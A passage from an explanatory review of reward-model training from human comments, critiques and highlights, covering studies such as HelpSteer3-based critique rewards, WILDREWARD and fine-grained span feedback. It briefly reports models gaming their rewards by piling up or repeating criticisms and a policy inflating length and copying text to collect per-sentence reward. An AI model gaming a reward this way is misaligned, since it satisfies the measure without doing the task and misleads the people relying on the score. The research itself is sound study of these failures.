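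Suppose the human critique gives all three faults of summary A as reasons to prefer B. A model that names the date and the tone has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, so it earns the full reward, just as it would if it had also named the late news. A model that names only the date has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and earns nothing extra. GPT-5-mini also has instructions to count only the fatal error if the human critique identifies one, such as a critical factual error. If the wrong date qualifies, a critique that presents all three faults as decisive has a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The most complete critique would then miss the extra reward, while one that named only the date would get it.

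This is a crude measure, but a human critique clearly helps the grader. The team labelled 49 model critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini gave the same label 86% of the time when it could compare a critique's main points with those of a human critique, and 49% when it judged the critique alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 92% and 73%.

The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a dataset released in 2025. Each item contains a prompt, two responses, a preference decided by a majority vote of people, and written critiques. The prompts cover general conversation, science and engineering, programming and several languages. Wang and colleagues used 36,255 items from it. Their roughly 128,000 other training items, from a dozen sources, had only a verdict, as is typical of existing data.

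The simplest way to combine the two kinds of data is to reward both the verdict and the critique on items with a human critique, and only the verdict on the rest. This did worse than ignoring the human critiques. The team blames inconsistent rewards: a right verdict with a poor critique earned the maximum on items without a human critique, but less on items with one. To fix this, they trained another model on the items with human critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They kept updating it during training because the critiques it had to judge kept changing. When they used the human critiques from only half of HelpSteer3, this method did about as well as using all of them. A project may therefore need critiques for only part of its data, though Wang and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the rest of the data comes from people with different preferences.

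Reward models trained this way chose the better response more often on all seven benchmarks than models trained on verdicts alone. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.648 with critiques and 0.616 without. But the seven individual scores with critiques average 0.634, so the gain is probably about 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. These figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters. One with 32 billion averaged 0.730, slightly below GPT-5 given only a prompt (0.746).

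The difference was larger when the team used the two 7-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy. The policy trained with critiques won 52% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result. Four language models judged the comparisons, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement. The results varied by judge, from 58% wins and 34% losses to 47% wins and 42% losses.

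The models also learned to raise their reward without writing better critiques. When the reward depended on recall alone, they piled up criticisms, which made them more likely to cover everything the person had written. With F1, they later began to repeat the same criticism, and the team had to tell the grader to check for repetition first. Anyone who rewards agreement with written comments will probably have to read the critiques throughout training.

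### Finding comments in ordinary conversations

All these methods need people to write comments. Chatbot users already do so without being asked, for example when they reply "No, the meeting was on 4 May." Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such replies in a large collection of real conversations. They read 223 of the conversations themselves and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 instances, pointed out an error, with or without a correction, in 31, asked for clarification in 24, and expressed satisfaction in only 9.

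A language model then searched the rest of the collection and marked 173,859 passages as feedback, though not very accurately. When the team compared its labels with their own, 43% of the passages it marked were feedback, and it found 58% of all the feedback. They fine-tuned language models on about 8,400 responses that users had liked, and a human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals 69% to 82% of the time. But the original models had not been trained for conversation, so almost any good examples would probably have helped. The team also did not train a reward model in this experiment.

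Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, did train one. They started with a different collection, in which about 82% of sampled follow-up messages expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model sorted the messages into levels of satisfaction, and the team discarded the neutral ones. This left about 186,000 responses, each with a grade:

| Grade | The user's reply |
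|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the response |
| 2 | Points out an error |
| 3 | Engages with the response, for instance with a relevant follow-up question |
| 4 | Expresses satisfaction |

The reward model learns to estimate the probabilities that a response deserves a grade above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If it gives summary A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.4. This method, called *ordinal regression*, uses the order of the grades without assuming that they are equally far apart.

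The larger of the two versions had mixed results on benchmarks. It scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch reward models that are misled by style and length, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model tested. It also came first at picking correct answers. But it scored 86.0% on a widely used general benchmark, where the best rival reached 95.1%, and it was about two points behind the best at predicting human preferences. With the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model, which is an advantage over hiring a few annotators.

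Users also complain without good reason. They sometimes object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the refusal then gets a low grade. Peng and colleagues found and fixed 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. With the fixes, the smaller version of the reward model preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without them. But the fixes also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the team doesn't discuss.

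Even honest replies can be hard to interpret. If a reader of summary A asks "Will the school buses still run?", Peng and colleagues would probably treat the question as engagement and give the summary a 3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues might class it as a request for clarification, which they count as mildly negative because the user expected the answer to be there already. Both readings are plausible, and if the reader were a hired annotator, researchers could ask which one was right.

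### What a single score loses

The comment on summary A points out an error, so it would probably earn the summary a grade of 2, and so would "You misspelled Norwood." This suggests a general objection to training reward models on comments. The model produces a single score, so most of the information in the comment is lost.

The objection is partly wrong, because a comment's effect on the reward model depends on how it enters training. The method of Sumers and colleagues also produces one score per output, but a remark about legal wording changes only the weight for legal wording. The next summary with a stiff sentence will lose points for that sentence, as the reader wanted. *WILDREWARD*, by contrast, discards the reader's reasons before training starts, so the reward model has to infer what was wrong with summary A from thousands of other grades, just as it would with comparisons.

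The experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much losing the reasons affects accuracy. Adding only a yes-or-no judgment of the critique improved accuracy by about 1.9 points over verdicts alone. In a smaller experiment, rounding the predicted rewards to 0 or 1 lowered average accuracy from 0.555 to 0.547. These differences are modest, but the benchmarks test only whether a model picks the better response, which it can do for the wrong reason.

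The benefit is clearer in a different test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers by following critiques from one reward model or the other and changing nothing else. On programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with critiques from the model trained on human reasons, and 82.3% with critiques from the model trained on verdicts. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. Training on comments seems to matter more when someone will use the critique than when they only need the verdict.

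The objection is stronger at the next stage, when the score trains the policy. Even if the reward model detects the wrong date by comparing summary A with the article, it can only give the summary a lower score. The policy doesn't receive the reader's correction, "4 May", so it has to generate a version with the right date by chance before it can learn that the date was the problem.

Some methods avoid this by using the comments to train the policy directly, without a reward model. Peng and colleagues describe two from 2025, which both collect users' complaints and rewrite the responses to address them. For summary A, a language model would read the comment and produce a new version for the training data, with the closure first, the date corrected and the stiff sentence rewritten. Jin and colleagues then use the old and new versions as a comparison for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO),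 a method that adjusts the policy to make the preferred version more likely. Liu and colleagues train the policy to imitate the new version.

The drawback is that each comment directly improves only the response it was about, and any wider improvement depends on the policy generalising. Peng and colleagues object that such methods cannot judge answers to new prompts, which a reward model can do throughout training. In their experiment, they used *WILDREWARD* to pick the best and worst of eight fresh answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and trained a policy on those pairs. Its average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. When they picked the pairs from answers collected before training, the average reached only 58.6%. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on rewritten responses, so it shows that scoring fresh answers helps, but not whether that benefit outweighs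 losing the detail that a score leaves out.

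## Checking whether words can identify the feature or part that is meant

All the methods for using comments depend on knowing what each comment is about. The comment "One sentence sounds like a legal notice" is useful only if the software can find that sentence and recognise legal wording in other summaries. The link between a piece of feedback and what it is about is its *reference*. A comment usually has to refer both to a part of the output being judged, such as the fourth sentence, and to a feature that other outputs may share, such as stiff wording, but it can identify one without identifying the other.

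People often don't make clear which feature or part they mean. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite real complaints to ChatGPT such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving better feedback. One was a lack of common ground, the shared knowledge that two people need to understand each other's remarks.

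### How reference fails

Some features have no shared name. A person may dislike the way a simulated robot walks, or the texture of a wall in a generated image, and have no better word for it than "odd". That word fits many other faults too, so a reward model learns little from it. Objects can also be hard to describe. According to RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell*, people can spend minutes or even hours looking for a text description that helps a robot recognise an unfamiliar part. The institute instead has a person show the robot the part.

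In other cases the words are clear, but the learner can't observe what they refer to. A reward model that scores summaries without the original article can't check whether "14 May" is wrong. If it trains on the reader's complaint anyway, it may learn something false, such as that summaries shouldn't mention meetings. The person's view can also be incomplete. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people who watched it in two dimensions. It learned to move into their line of sight instead of reaching for the object, because they couldn't see the difference. A comment such as "good grasp" would have referred to a grasp that never happened.

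"The start is good" doesn't specify how much of the output is good. If a robot takes ten steps and the person means the first two, software that interprets "the start" as the first five will label three steps as good without any evidence. It can be just as unclear which other outputs a comment applies to. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone who doesn't know the word "rook" says that the piece in the corner moves along rows and columns. The listener knows which piece this is, but not whether the opponent's piece of the same shape moves the same way.

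Vague predicates such as "too formal" have no fixed threshold, since wording that is stiff in a local paper is normal in a council notice. A language model may also interpret such words differently from people. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for pairs of words that had similar effects on a language model's writing although people expected them not to. When they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text, the result was more dishonest than the ordinary version 97% of the time. When they asked it to make text "humorous", the edits were more demeaning every time. Their method searches for the worst cases, and they tested only two small models, which are now old. They also studied instructions rather than feedback, but a language model that turns "make it livelier" into training labels could make the same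 kind of mistake.

Some comments depend on history that the learner doesn't have. If someone comments "Better than last time, but still stiff," a learner that receives only the current version can't identify what improved.

Finally, usage differs between cultures. If the reader of summary A had typed "the meeting was on 4/5", a British annotator would read 4 May and an American one 5 April. The misreading is hard to notice because both dates make sense. Casper and colleagues raise this problem but give no figures for how often it causes errors.

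### Comments on a path through a grid

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, encountered several of these failures in an experiment with 26 people, most of them university students. An agent crossed a grid of 50 squares in ten steps, moving up or to the right each time. It was supposed to follow a grey path to a yellow star, which the participants could see but the agent couldn't. In each of four rounds, the participants watched the agent's attempt and then typed a comment.

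The researchers placed pictures of four household objects, such as a chair and a clock, on the grid so that people could refer to them. An object detector found these *landmarks*, and a program gave GPT-4o their names and positions, the comment, and the squares the agent had visited. GPT-4o first classified the comment by type, because "to the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a past step or a recommendation for a future one. It then listed the squares the comment was about and labelled each one 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). For the comment "go above the clock", it labelled the square above the clock 1.

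The reward model kept an estimate for each square of the probability that it was on the path:

estimate = (0.5 + number of 1 labels) / (1 + number of labels)

The estimate for every square started at 0.5. One positive label raised it to 0.75 and a second to 0.83, while one positive and one negative label brought it back to 0.5. After each comment, the program calculated the route with the highest total score, and the agent took that route in the next round.

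At first, participants received no advice on wording. One wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which anyone looking at the screen would understand, but GPT-4o's input contained neither the path nor the star, whose locations the agent had to learn. Another participant told the agent to go back to its first attempt, which GPT-4o had no record of. Others gave directions such as "go up more on the right", which the reward model couldn't use because it scored squares, not moves.

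The researchers then wrote short instructions asking people not to compare attempts, mention the path or the star, or give directions. People were to identify squares by step number or by their position relative to the furniture, and say which were good or bad. With these instructions, a participant looking at the same grid wrote "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." The comments didn't get longer, averaging 17.3 words with instructions and 17.5 without.

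The share of correct labels rose by 19.1%, to 70.6%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. If it is in percentage points, only 51.5% of the labels from uninstructed comments were correct, hardly better than a coin toss. If it is relative, about 59% were correct. Either way, uninstructed comments did worse than comparisons, in which participants chose the better of two routes and 63.7% of the labels were correct.

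The researchers also counted how often the agent followed the path exactly after four rounds. The last two rows of the table are simulations in which a program gave perfect feedback.

| Feedback | Exact path after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Comparisons | 0% |
| An overall verdict in words, such as "it is horrible" | 0% |
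| Perfect label for each square visited | 25.0% |
| Perfect total for the whole route | 0% |

The 25.5% is 13 of 51 runs. The zeros don't mean that the agent learned nothing, because an exact match is a hard test and the average number of steps off the path fell in every condition. With instructed comments, it fell by 42% after one round and to about a third of its starting value after four, significantly lower than with comparisons. Without instructions, comments and comparisons did not differ significantly. So in this study, comments were better than comparisons only when people referred to things the software could identify.

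The two simulations both used perfect information about the same path, but one scored each square and the other gave every square on a route the same score. After four rounds, the agent made less than half as many errors when each square had its own score. A comment can apply to one step, a few steps or the whole route, so the software has to work out which. If it applies "the end was wrong" to all ten steps, it loses most of the benefit of the comment.

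Even with instructions, people's comments led to very different labels. When two people commented on the same grids, only 22% of their combined labels came from both people's comments, up from 10% without instructions. Part of this difference is harmless, because one person may mention the first steps and another the last.

Newer language models helped as well. The researchers ran the same comments through several models and measured the average number of errors after four rounds:

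| Language model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Sonar-reasoning, the best model tested | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Instructing people therefore helped about as much as replacing the weakest model with the best one. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably interpret the comments better. But no model can locate a grey path that is missing from its input, and the researchers couldn't supply the path without revealing the answer. With news summaries, the missing information is often the article, which a designer can add.

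The researchers also tested the method on two harder tasks. One of them wrote the comments, so the results show what someone who knows the system can achieve, not what ordinary annotators would. In the first task, called Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints had to touch a target. The researchers added coloured circles and a time counter to the video so that a comment could mention the blue circle or frames 4 to 8. Ten comments raised the reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, the arm at first kept folding up completely, and it would have needed many more comparisons to approach the target.

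In the second task, an agent had to turn a Rubik's Cube until the front face showed an orange X. Ten comments were enough to teach it this, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. Training on a formula that rewarded correct squares also failed, because the agent got stuck with three of the five squares orange. The first comment explained that the goal was an orange X made of both diagonals. A person choosing between two videos can't communicate that if neither video contains an X.

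### What words do better than pointing

As the cube shows, words have the clear advantage that they can refer to something absent. Nobody can highlight an X that the agent hasn't made or a quotation that a summary has left out.

Words can also give reasons and conditions. The comment "The article gives 4 May" explains what is wrong with "14 May", which a mark alone would not do. The instruction "Avoid legal wording, except when quoting the council" includes an exception. Conveying that exception through marks would take many examples, some where legal wording is acceptable and some where it isn't.

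Words are also good at conveying general rules, and experiments on human teaching help show why. The 2023 study by Sumers and colleagues used a game much like the one in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, in which a teacher helps a learner collect the right objects, but only some teachers sent messages. The others demonstrated by playing the same level while the learner watched. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Some teacher-learner pairs had a simple rule, such as "blue objects are good", while others had a rule that combined features, such as "solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good".

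After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learners which of the eight kinds of object were good. Learners who had received messages answered correctly more often than those who had watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

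*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern for artificial agents that had to invent their own ways of teaching. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones.

But words lose this advantage when the teacher can't see the features. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, an earlier study with almost the same title, used a similar game in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Half the teaching conditions hid the shapes and colours from the teacher, who could see only where each object was and what it was worth. These were the learners' average final scores:

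| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only places and values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Messages from teachers who couldn't see the features didn't help on average, since players with no teacher also averaged 59. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was true of that screen but didn't help on the next. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the features, because a teacher can collect the valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

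The 2020 study also shows that when a teacher demonstrates by collecting a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether pink things, circles or only pink circles are valuable. Only learners whose teachers could see and name the features gave pink circles the right importance. However, even these teachers' accurate comments could leave out a lot. Many mentioned the most valuable objects at once but said that triangles were worthless only later, if at all.

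In the 2023 study, people who taught one of the harder rules by demonstration found the task easy, but their learners found it difficult. When teachers used messages instead, both found it easy if the teacher could name the features and hard if not. An annotator who highlights or corrects a summary is like a teacher who demonstrates, because the reward model has to infer the reason for the highlight or correction.

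Demonstrations also depend on the demonstrator's purpose. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people who moved across coloured tiles to teach someone visited a wider variety of tiles and retraced their steps more often than people who were only doing the task. An annotator who knows a model will learn from an example may therefore choose a more informative one. Most demonstrators in the studies by Sumers and colleagues, however, just played for the highest score.

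Demonstrations are often still better than words for teaching physical skills. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and martial arts rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialized vocabularies. The same probably applies to teaching a robot its gait. The 2020 study suggests demonstrating the general behaviour first, then using words to correct the details.

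These experiments may understate how well language works between people, because learners couldn't reply. In ordinary conversation, a listener confused by "the good one" can ask which one. But the restriction is realistic for comments on a model's output, because most annotators type into a form and get no follow-up questions.

### Whether more precise references solve the problem

Arguably, most of these failures come from careless wording. Annotators can quote the faulty phrase, number the sentences, give timestamps or refer to landmarks. If "one sentence" is ambiguous, for example, they can write "sentence 4".

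This objection is largely right when the task is to identify a part of an output. "Sentence 4" is as short as "one sentence" and is unambiguous. An interface can make this even easier. In *DirectGPT* (2023), users can click on an object, such as a word or part of an image, to insert an unambiguous reference to it into a typed request. This works well because it combines words with pointing, so it supports using both together more than relying on words. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people try a chatbot interface with six aids for giving feedback, and the participants gave better and more frequent feedback than with the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

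Words can identify the part without identifying the feature, though. Teachers who saw only the objects' positions and values could still refer to individual objects, such as the first one the learner had collected. One teacher in the 2023 study even gave the value of every object in every round. But these teachers generally taught less effectively than those who could name shapes and colours, even though they wrote more. The researchers wondered whether this was because the scattered layout made objects hard to describe, but a follow-up with a more regular layout gave the same result.

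Landmarks worked in the study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues because the path stayed in the same place, so if the square above the clock was right in one round, it was right in the next. With summaries, a bad fourth sentence in one doesn't mean the next summary's fourth sentence is bad too. "Sentence 4 is bad" therefore shows the reward model where one example of a fault is, much as a highlight does, but the model has to infer what the fault is.

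Pointing to the exact sentence also does little to clarify a vague comment about it. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on how people learn from feedback, including an analysis that found feedback harmful in 38% of cases. The review reports that useful feedback identifies a target, compares the current performance with it and helps the learner close the gap. "Sentence 4 is too formal" describes the current performance but not the target. "Sentence 4 should sound like a neighbour explaining the plan" gives a target, though annotators may still disagree about when a sentence has reached it.

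References also have drawbacks, many of which create work for the designer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues needed an object detector for their landmarks and had to write a separate prompt by hand for each task. They also had to name the squares as on a chessboard, such as b3, because older language models confused the two numbers in a position like (2, 3). Supplying an article or earlier drafts solves some problems of perception and history, but it makes the input longer and more expensive to process.

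Making references clear can take annotators extra time. They may have to pause a video to read the time, or search a long answer for the sentence they mean. The grid experiment suggests that clear references needn't make comments longer, but it didn't measure how long people took to write them. Its instructions also banned directions of movement and comparisons with earlier attempts, although people naturally used both. Participants who followed the instructions couldn't say, for example, that the second attempt was better than the fourth.

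A reference can also be too precise. If a robot limps throughout a video but the annotator gives only the time at which the limp is easiest to see, the reward model may learn that the rest of the walk is fine.

### A check for unclear comments

A designer can test a sample of comments before collecting thousands. Give a second person the comment, the output and everything else the reward model will receive, but nothing more. Then ask four questions:

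1. Can you see everything the comment mentions or depends on?
2. Which part of the output is it about?
3. Which of these two other outputs has the same fault?
4. What change would fix the fault, and how would you know that it was enough?

The annotator then compares the answers with what they meant. For the comment on summary A ("The meeting was on 4 May. One sentence sounds like a legal notice, and the closure should come first."), the likely results are:

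| Question | Wrong date | Stiff tone | Late news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see it? | Only with the article | Yes | Yes |
| Right part? | Yes, the summary mentions only one meeting | Uncertain, since there are six sentences | Yes, the last sentence |
| Same fault elsewhere? | Yes, with the other articles | Probably | Uncertain, since most articles don't involve a closure |
| Clear fix? | Yes, "4 May" | Partly, since the right tone is a matter of degree | Yes, move it to the top |

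Several language models can replace the second person when there are too many comments to check by hand. In the grid experiment, 84% of the labels that all five models produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one model produced. Even when all the models agree, they may be making the same mistake.

After this check, a clearer comment on summary A would be: "The article gives 4 May for the meeting, not 14 May. Sentence 4 is too stiff for a local paper. The closure should come first because it is the main news." This has 31 words instead of 19. If the original took 30 seconds to type, this version would take about 49. Under the earlier assumptions, comments give more information per minute than highlights as long as they take less than 114 seconds. The stiff sentence is now easy to find, and the reason for moving the closure applies to other news stories. But the designer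 still has to give the reward model the article, because without it the model can't check the dates in the next summary, however the comment is worded.

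## Collecting and using highlights

A reader who highlights the stiff sentence in summary A identifies exactly which sentence they mean. A designer still has to turn the highlight into scores that can train a policy, and decide what to infer about the unmarked text.

### From a mark to a score

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, developed a method with four steps:

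1. Cut each output into units, such as sentences.
2. Label every unit for each type of error. A unit that overlaps a mark of that type gets the label "error", and the rest get "no error".
3. For each type of error, train a reward model to predict the labels. It scores a unit +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one.
4. During policy training, multiply each model's scores by a weight and add them up.

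The policy receives a reward at each token t:

reward(t) = Σ wₖ · Rₖ(unit that ends at t) − c · ln(p(t) / p₀(t))

Rₖ is the score from the model for error type k, and wₖ is its weight. The sum is zero unless a unit ends at t. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and c sets its size. p(t) and p₀(t) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give the token.

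For summary A, suppose one model checks each sentence for wrong facts, with a weight of 0.5, and another checks each sentence for tone, with a weight of 0.3. A third scores the order of the whole summary, also with a weight of 0.3. If all three agree with the reader, and we leave out the penalty, the rewards are:

| Unit | Facts | Tone | Order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1, 2, 5 and 6 | +1 | +1 | | 0.8 each |
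| Sentence 3 (wrong date) | −1 | +1 | | −0.2 |
| Sentence 4 (stiff) | +1 | −1 | | 0.2 |
| Whole summary (late news) | | | −1 | −0.3 |

The total is 2.9. A reward model trained on comparisons would also produce a total, but the policy would receive all of it at the last word. Here the policy receives the −0.2 at the end of sentence 3. The learning algorithm attributes each reward only to the words before it, so the penalty for the date does not count against sentences 4 to 6.

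Adding up the scores favors longer summaries, because every acceptable sentence adds 0.8. A summary with three faultless sentences in the right order would score only 2.7, less than A, which has three faults. Deleting sentence 3 would raise A's score to 3.1. Correcting the date would raise it to 3.9, but deletion is easier for a policy to discover.

When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model that penalised irrelevant text, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts from its source material. They attribute this to a trade-off between relevance and completeness. The reward formula may also have contributed, since the policy earned a reward for factual accuracy with each correct sentence it copied.

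Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer and raised the share of sentences that the fact model accepted from 76% to 86%. A person who compares two answers decides whether extra detail is worth the extra length, but with highlights, the designer decides this by choosing the weights.

### Highlights against comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested the method on questions that a policy had to answer from Wikipedia passages. They used 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions, with human-written answers, to train the starting policy. For the rest, 15 workers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors in one answer per question.

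| Type of error | Unit | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Some of this agreement is due to chance. About half the sentence parts in the training data contained an error of the first type, so two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Correcting for chance turns the 83% agreement on this type into roughly 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 85% agreement on missing information becomes 0.6, because three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, which makes chance agreement more likely. Both scores are still respectable. The team reports that workers agreed more on each type of error than on comparisons, and attributes this to the more concrete definitions.

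For the comparisons, the same group of workers judged four answers to each question in pairs, which took about six minutes per question, the same as marking one answer. A reward model trained on roughly 15,000 of these choices picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time. The model for missing information picked the more complete answer 71% of the time, but a program generated its pairs, which probably made them less noisy than people's overall preferences.

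Workers then judged the trained policies on 200 new questions. The policy trained on highlights made fewer errors of each type than the one trained on comparisons. Its answer was more complete for 19.5% of the questions and less complete for 9.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, workers preferred its answer for 30.5% of the questions, preferred the other policy's for 24.5%, and called the rest ties. If workers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as this one (61 to 49) would still occur nearly three times in ten. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that highlights reduce the errors people were asked to mark, but weak evidence that people prefer the resulting answers overall.

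The two policies also differed in the number of reward models (three versus one), not just the location of the feedback. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of location in a separate experiment on toxic language, using the same automatic toxicity scorer for two policies. One policy received a single score for the whole text. The other received a score after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence, so a sentence that raised toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6 earned −0.5. For each prompt, they sampled four texts and recorded the highest toxicity. This averaged 0.130 with whole-text scores and 0.081 with sentence scores, compared with 0.192 before training. The experiment used no human highlights, but it suggests that a policy learns more when the reward shows where the fault is.

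### Disagreement about what to mark

Exact agreement on where an error begins and ends was low in the question-answering study, which is why the team moved to larger units. Suppose three readers notice the wrong date in summary A. One marks "14 May", one marks "on 14 May" and one marks the whole sentence. Here the F1 score measures how many words two marks share:

| Mark | F1 with "14 May" | Label for sentence 3 |
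|---|---|---|
| "14 May" | 1 | Error |
| "on 14 May" | 0.80 | Error |
| The whole sentence | 0.24 | Error |

The disagreement disappears at the sentence level. But the label then also covers thirteen words that are fine, and the reward model has to learn from other examples that dates rather than public meetings were the problem.

Rules about where a mark should start and end don't fully resolve disagreement between annotators. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false statements in fake news, included such rules, for example to leave out prepositions at either end of a mark. Annotators still found it hard to agree on exact boundaries, but agreement was much higher when overlapping marks counted as a match. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports the same disagreement over how much to mark around a figure such as "5000 mAh". Its annotators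 hardly agreed on which passages were misleading. Rankings of the competing systems based on their marks were still consistent, probably because such differences average out over many texts. A reward model trained on every individual mark is less protected from these differences.

Larger units can't help when people mark different errors altogether. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of marks on the same translations. They counted two marks as a match if they shared a single character, and F1 still reached only 0.51. In other words, about half of one annotator's marks touched nothing that another had marked. When the marks also had to name the same type of error, the scores fell further:

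| Type of error | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 |
| Register (level of formality) | 0.00 |

The problem with the fourth sentence of summary A is its register. The zero is partly an artefact, because register errors were less common and one annotator may label as awkward wording what another labels as a register error. Even so, a reward model for tone would probably need many annotators per text, or a much clearer definition than "too formal".

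CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark what they liked and disliked in long answers, and found negligible agreement on the exact marks. They argue that this isn't real disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to mark everything and might have endorsed each other's marks. This seems right, but incomplete marking causes a problem for the second step of the method, which labels every unmarked unit "no error". If a reader of summary A stops after marking the date, the stiff sentence enters the training data as an example of good tone. If readers catch one of the summary's two faults on average, about one in five of the sentences labelled as fine is bad.

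One remedy is to have somebody check the marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised earlier marks on translations, and agreement between separate groups of annotators rose. But people can defer to marks they should reject. When the researchers planted false error marks, the median rater left 9% of them in place for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, and one rater kept 79%. Planting a few false marks is therefore an easy way to find reviewers who aren't reading.

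### Who does the marking now

Most recent work tries to avoid paying people to mark text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that human labels for steps or tokens can't scale to the amount of data used in training today. It lists two alternatives: a language model can do the marking, or a reward model can learn scores for small units from judgements of whole outputs. *Text2Grad* (2025) used GPT-4o to write a critique of each summary and pick out up to two good and two poor phrases.

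It is unclear how far such marks can be trusted. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) concludes that language models can mark text reliably if they have detailed guidelines, but the results for translation are less encouraging. Almaghout and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and others that are no longer the strongest. The best scored 0.44 against human marks, while people scored 0.51 against one another. For minor errors, the scores were 0.17 and 0.33. The models also counted so poorly that at least 80% of the positions they gave didn't match the text they were marking, and the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead. It is therefore better to ask a language model for quotations than for positions.

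CH-Wang and colleagues still have people mark the answers, but they use the highlights without training a reward model. A language model rewrites each disliked passage in turn, and every before-and-after pair becomes a comparison for training the policy. Human judges rated a policy trained on only 277 marked answers 169 Elo points above one trained on plain choices between answers, which corresponds to winning 73% of the time. The margin of error is wide, from 51% to 81%. When the team cut the number of pairs to match the other policy's, the rating fell only from 1634 to 1620, so having more pairs per answer can't be the main reason for the gain.

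*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) keeps the reward model and uses marks as a secondary training signal. The model scores grammar corrections and learns mainly from comparisons, but during training it also predicts whether a correction fixes each marked error in the original sentence. This discourages it from giving high scores to fluent text that leaves the errors in place. The model doesn't need marks after training.

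### Marks on images and on an agent's actions

A flaw in an image, such as a sixth finger, is easier to click on than to describe. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected annotations on 18,000 images that models had generated from written prompts. Three annotators examined each image. They clicked on places that looked implausible and on places that didn't match the prompt, clicked on the words in the prompt that the image didn't depict correctly, and rated the image on four five-point scales.

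Each click marked a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. If two people aim at the same hand but click one radius apart, their disks share only 39% of their area. The team averaged the three annotators' disks into a heatmap, so areas that all three marked got the highest value and areas that only one marked got a third of that value.

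A model trained on this data predicted implausible regions moderately well, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the human heatmaps. For regions that didn't match the prompt, the correlation was 0.21. Liang and colleagues suspect that these marks were noisier, partly because it is unclear where to mark an object that isn't there. Annotators can avoid this problem by clicking on words in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a snake on a mushroom and the image has no mushroom, they can click "mushroom". But the model found only 34% of the words that people had clicked.

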